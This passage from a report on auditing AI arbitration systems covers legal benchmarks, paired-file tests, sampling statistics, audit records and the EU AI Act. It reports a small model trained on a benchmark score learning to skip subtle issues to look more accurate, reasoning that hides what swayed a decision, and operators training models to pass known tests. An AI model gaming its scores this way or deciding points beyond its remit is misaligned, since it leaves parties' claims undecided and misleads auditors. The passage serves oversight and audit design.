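AI could do this work more cheaply, but it grades leniently. In the same study, the best commercial models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. The grader that Lee and colleagues examined most closely tended to overstate coverage because it treated similar but distinct legal concepts as the same. In an audit, that error would hide omissions. It could also hide excess if the grader matched a new defence to something vaguely similar in the owner's submission.

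### What existing benchmarks measure

The same Korean project, LEGIT, comes fairly close to measuring omission. It turned 24,406 civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues. Each tree starts with the plaintiff's request, branches into the parties' arguments, and records the court's conclusion on each. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's request, predicts the court's order, and gives its reasoning. It can earn five points for the right order, two for mentioning the issues, and three for resolving them correctly.

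The score has no penalty for extra issues, so a model would lose no points for bringing up a deadline that neither party raised. Because the list comes from the judgment, it may also omit an argument that the court overlooked.

When Lee and colleagues used the LEGIT score as a reward to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, the model got more orders and issues right but mentioned fewer issues. They think it learned to avoid subtle issues that it might get wrong. An AI arbitrator that learned to do the same would look more accurate while leaving more of the parties' points undecided, so an operator should measure omissions again after every round of training.

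*TriBench-Ko* has scores called "adjudicative overreach" and "omission", but they don't measure excess and omission in the sense used here. The benchmark has 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean court decisions and complaints. GPT-5.4 scored 0.877 out of 1 on overreach and 0.533 on omission.

In TriBench-Ko, overreach means taking over the judge's role. The model is shown a statement written as though the AI were the court, such as a declaration that "the facts are established", and should reject it as unsuitable for an assistant. In one case, the Korean Supreme Court had held a mortgage contract void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it. GPT-4o accepted a summary arguing that it would be better to treat the contract as merely voidable. This doesn't test whether a ruling exceeds the parties' claims. An AI arbitrator that drafts awards also has to write findings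 of fact, so something that counts as a fault in TriBench-Ko would be part of its job.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.581 for omission in TriBench-Ko, on a version of the score where guessing would earn 0.5. Omission there concerns incomplete summaries and similar texts, not claims left undecided, but the result is relevant to auditing awards with AI because checking an award for a missing counterclaim is a similar task. An operator should therefore test a model on this task before relying on it to find what another AI left out.

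Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, ran 100 Chinese civil cases through a simulated trial with an AI judge, plaintiff and defendant. Kimi K2.5 then compared each simulated judgment with the real one and separately scored the overall conclusion, who was liable, the amounts, the legal basis, and the handling of multiple parties or claims. Compared with writing a judgment directly from the facts, the simulated trial raised the total score only from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi K2.5 as the judge, and by about 0.35 with DeepSeek and GLM models as judges.

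None of the five scores compares the judgment with the claims the plaintiff made. If the real court overlooked a claim, a simulated judge could lose marks for correctly addressing it. The last score could detect some omissions, but only those the real court didn't also make.

A benchmark that tests whether an AI arbitrator stays within its remit would need case files containing a known point that no party raised, a stated rule for handling such points, and a score for how the arbitrator responds to the point as well as for the result. None of LEGIT, TriBench-Ko and the court simulation has all three.

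### The paired-file test

Counting points can't catch an arbitrator that rejects the invoices because of the missed deadline but gives lack of detail as the reason. The written reasoning may not reveal this either, since models often leave out what influenced them. The paired-file test compares results instead. The auditor takes files in which nobody mentions the deadline and prepares two versions of each, one where the builder gave notice on time and one where the notice was late. If the AI is required to ignore the deadline, both versions should get the same result, apart from random variation.

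Here is an example with invented figures. An auditor has 400 separate files and randomly assigns 200 to each version. Claimants win 82% of the cases with timely notice and 70% of those with late notice. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.042

The 12-point gap is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 tests, so the deadline very probably affects the results.

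Running the same files both ways gives stronger evidence, because the strength of the claims no longer differs between the groups. Suppose the auditor gets the same two percentages from 200 files, each run in both versions:

| | Claimant wins with late notice | Claimant loses with late notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant wins with timely notice | 134 | 30 |
| Claimant loses with timely notice | 6 | 30 |

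The result changed in 36 files, against the claimant in 30 and in the claimant's favour in 6. If the changes were random, they would split about evenly. The difference of 24 is four standard errors from an even split. The auditor should also run some files twice without changing anything, to see how many results still change.

A model that never read the deadline clause would pass this test. The auditor therefore needs a third version in which the builder should lose, because the owner does invoke the deadline and the builder has no answer to it.

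The edited files need to be consistent. If the notice has a new date but a later email still mentions the old one, the model may count the discrepancy against the builder. The date can also be legitimately relevant. For example, the owner may have argued that the builder's records of the work are less reliable because the builder waited a year to ask for payment. A lawyer should check that the date has no bearing on any issue the parties raised.

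The auditor should also compare the sums awarded and the individual findings, because an influence can reduce an award without changing who wins. Small effects take many more files to detect. With separate groups, a fall from 82% to 79% would take about 2,800 files per group to show up as clearly as the 12-point gap did with 200 per group.

Each type of unraised point also needs its own test. In TriBench-Ko, GPT-5.4 was right on 90% of the paired items that changed a person's nationality, but only 65% of those that changed gender. These figures come from a small set of cases, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that ignores missed deadlines will also ignore lapsed licences.

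Chen and colleagues used a similar method on 30 of their cases, changing one condition at a time. Presenting the evidence in a different order reduced the total score from 5.47 to 5.09, and instructing the judge to care about closing cases efficiently reduced it from 5.47 to 4.89. These scores measure similarity to the real judgment, so they don't show which side gained. But they suggest that an operator who adds a sentence about efficiency to the prompt should repeat the audit.

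The operator shouldn't see the test files beforehand. If it knew that the auditor always changed the date of a notice, it could train the model to pass that test without changing how the model handles other unraised points.

### What a clean sample proves

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen awards and finds no breaches, the true breach rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean awards would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Over 10,000 disputes, a 1% rate would mean 100 awards that went outside the case.

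This assumes that the auditor notices every breach. An auditor who catches half of them can rule out only breach rates above 2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean awards and a perfect auditor.

For a system as new as the American Arbitration Association's, an auditor would have to start with test files. Once there are enough real awards, the auditor should take a random sample and also check suspicious ones, such as those that cite a statute neither side mentioned. The suspicious awards are more likely to contain breaches, so adding them to the random sample would make the estimated breach rate too high.

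### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can calculate excess and omission from the final award and the submissions, but can't use them to find where an error came from or rerun the case.

| Record | What the auditor can check |
| --- | --- |
| Submissions as filed, with dates | What each party raised, and whether the other side could still answer |
| Every version of the list of issues, with the source of each change | Whether the software, a party or the arbitrator added or dropped a point |
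| Summaries that one stage of the system passes to the next | Whether a point disappeared before the decision |
| Model version, instructions, settings and retrieved legal texts | Whether a rerun uses the same system, and where a rule of law came from |
| Log of unraised points, with any letters to the parties | Whether the system ignored, notified or referred each point as the rule required |
| The AI's draft and the final award | What the human arbitrator changed |

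In the Chinese simulation, the AI judge relied on summaries of the earlier stages of the trial, which are easy to overlook because nobody treats them as decisions. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the model that wrote the summaries, the total score fell from 5.47 to 5.07 with one weaker model and to 5.00 with another. The scores for liability and amounts fell more than the score for legal basis. An auditor who saw only the final judgment might blame the judge for missing a point that the summary had left out.

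The Polish system's records are a good starting point for the log. For each allegation, it stored a one-sentence statement of the alleged breach, the provisions the company cited, the facts it relied on, whether the system could decide the allegation, and the outcome. An arbitration service could add who raised the point and where. If "who raised it" is empty, the auditor can see that the system may have gone beyond what the parties raised.

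Keeping these records also creates a risk. The log for the builder's case would show that the system noticed a missed deadline but didn't raise it. An owner who read the log after paying $45,000 would learn that they had overlooked a complete defence, and would probably look for a way to reopen the case. The parties should agree in advance that an independent auditor can read the log but they can't, except perhaps under a court order. Because the parties would then depend on the auditor, the operator shouldn't be able to dismiss the auditor for finding breaches.

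### How much the human reviewer catches

The human arbitrator who reviews the AI's draft may trust it too much. *AI arbitrators*, a note the law firm Travers Smith wrote before the American Arbitration Association launched its system, warns of automation bias, people's tendency to favour what a machine has produced. The firm thought parties would want to know whether the reviewer had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case, and on what basis, but the Association had not indicated that it would tell them.

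Publishing how often arbitrators change the draft would help, but the figure is ambiguous. If they change 3% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the arbitrators may be barely reading them. An operator could tell which by giving arbitrators practice cases whose drafts contain planted errors, such as a defence that nobody raised or a missing counterclaim. The errors they miss would show how much protection their review provides, especially against omissions, which are harder to notice.

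A simpler safeguard is to have the arbitrator read the submissions and write a list of issues before opening the AI's draft. Software can then show how that list differs from the AI's. The arbitrator has to decide what the case is about without the AI's help, and the auditor gets an independent version of *R* without extra work. This uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and an arbitrator with five business days to issue an award may resent it.

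### Court challenges

A court can't replace an audit, because it sees an award only after the arbitrator has issued it, and only if the losing side complains. The grounds for setting an award aside are narrow, and a builder who lost because of hidden influence may not know there is anything to complain about. In a $60,000 dispute, legal costs could also deter a builder who does know.

The awards that reach a court are also a poor sample. The Singapore Court of Appeal's figure of about 20% successful applications measures how often challengers win, but not how often arbitrators exceed their remit. An operator could therefore learn very little from a year without a successful challenge.

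Judgments are more useful for deciding what counts as a breach. An auditor could test its reviewers on the facts of decided cases, including *CAJ v CAI* and *RAV*, and see whether they agree with the judges about which points were within the dispute. Reviewers who got those wrong would need more training before they checked real awards.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will regulate some of these systems before they produce a decision, by placing stricter requirements on those it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), lists systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also lists systems intended "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration. DATUREX's *Recital 61* explains that the alternative dispute resolution category applies when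 the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a binding award does.

An AI that drafts awards would almost certainly qualify. European Commission guidance gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the applicable law and drafts all or part of a judgment. Triage tools are less certain to qualify. Software that only sends a file to the right department doesn't seem to fit the wording, but software that labels a claim "likely to fail" has to interpret the facts and the law.

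These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The others were still in development.

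The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but accuracy depends on what counts as the right answer. If a developer tests an AI arbitrator against awards that apply all the law in the file, the system could score highly on accuracy while routinely deciding points nobody raised. A standard for dispute resolution should therefore require developers to state the remit they tested against and to report excess, omission and paired-file test results alongside accuracy.
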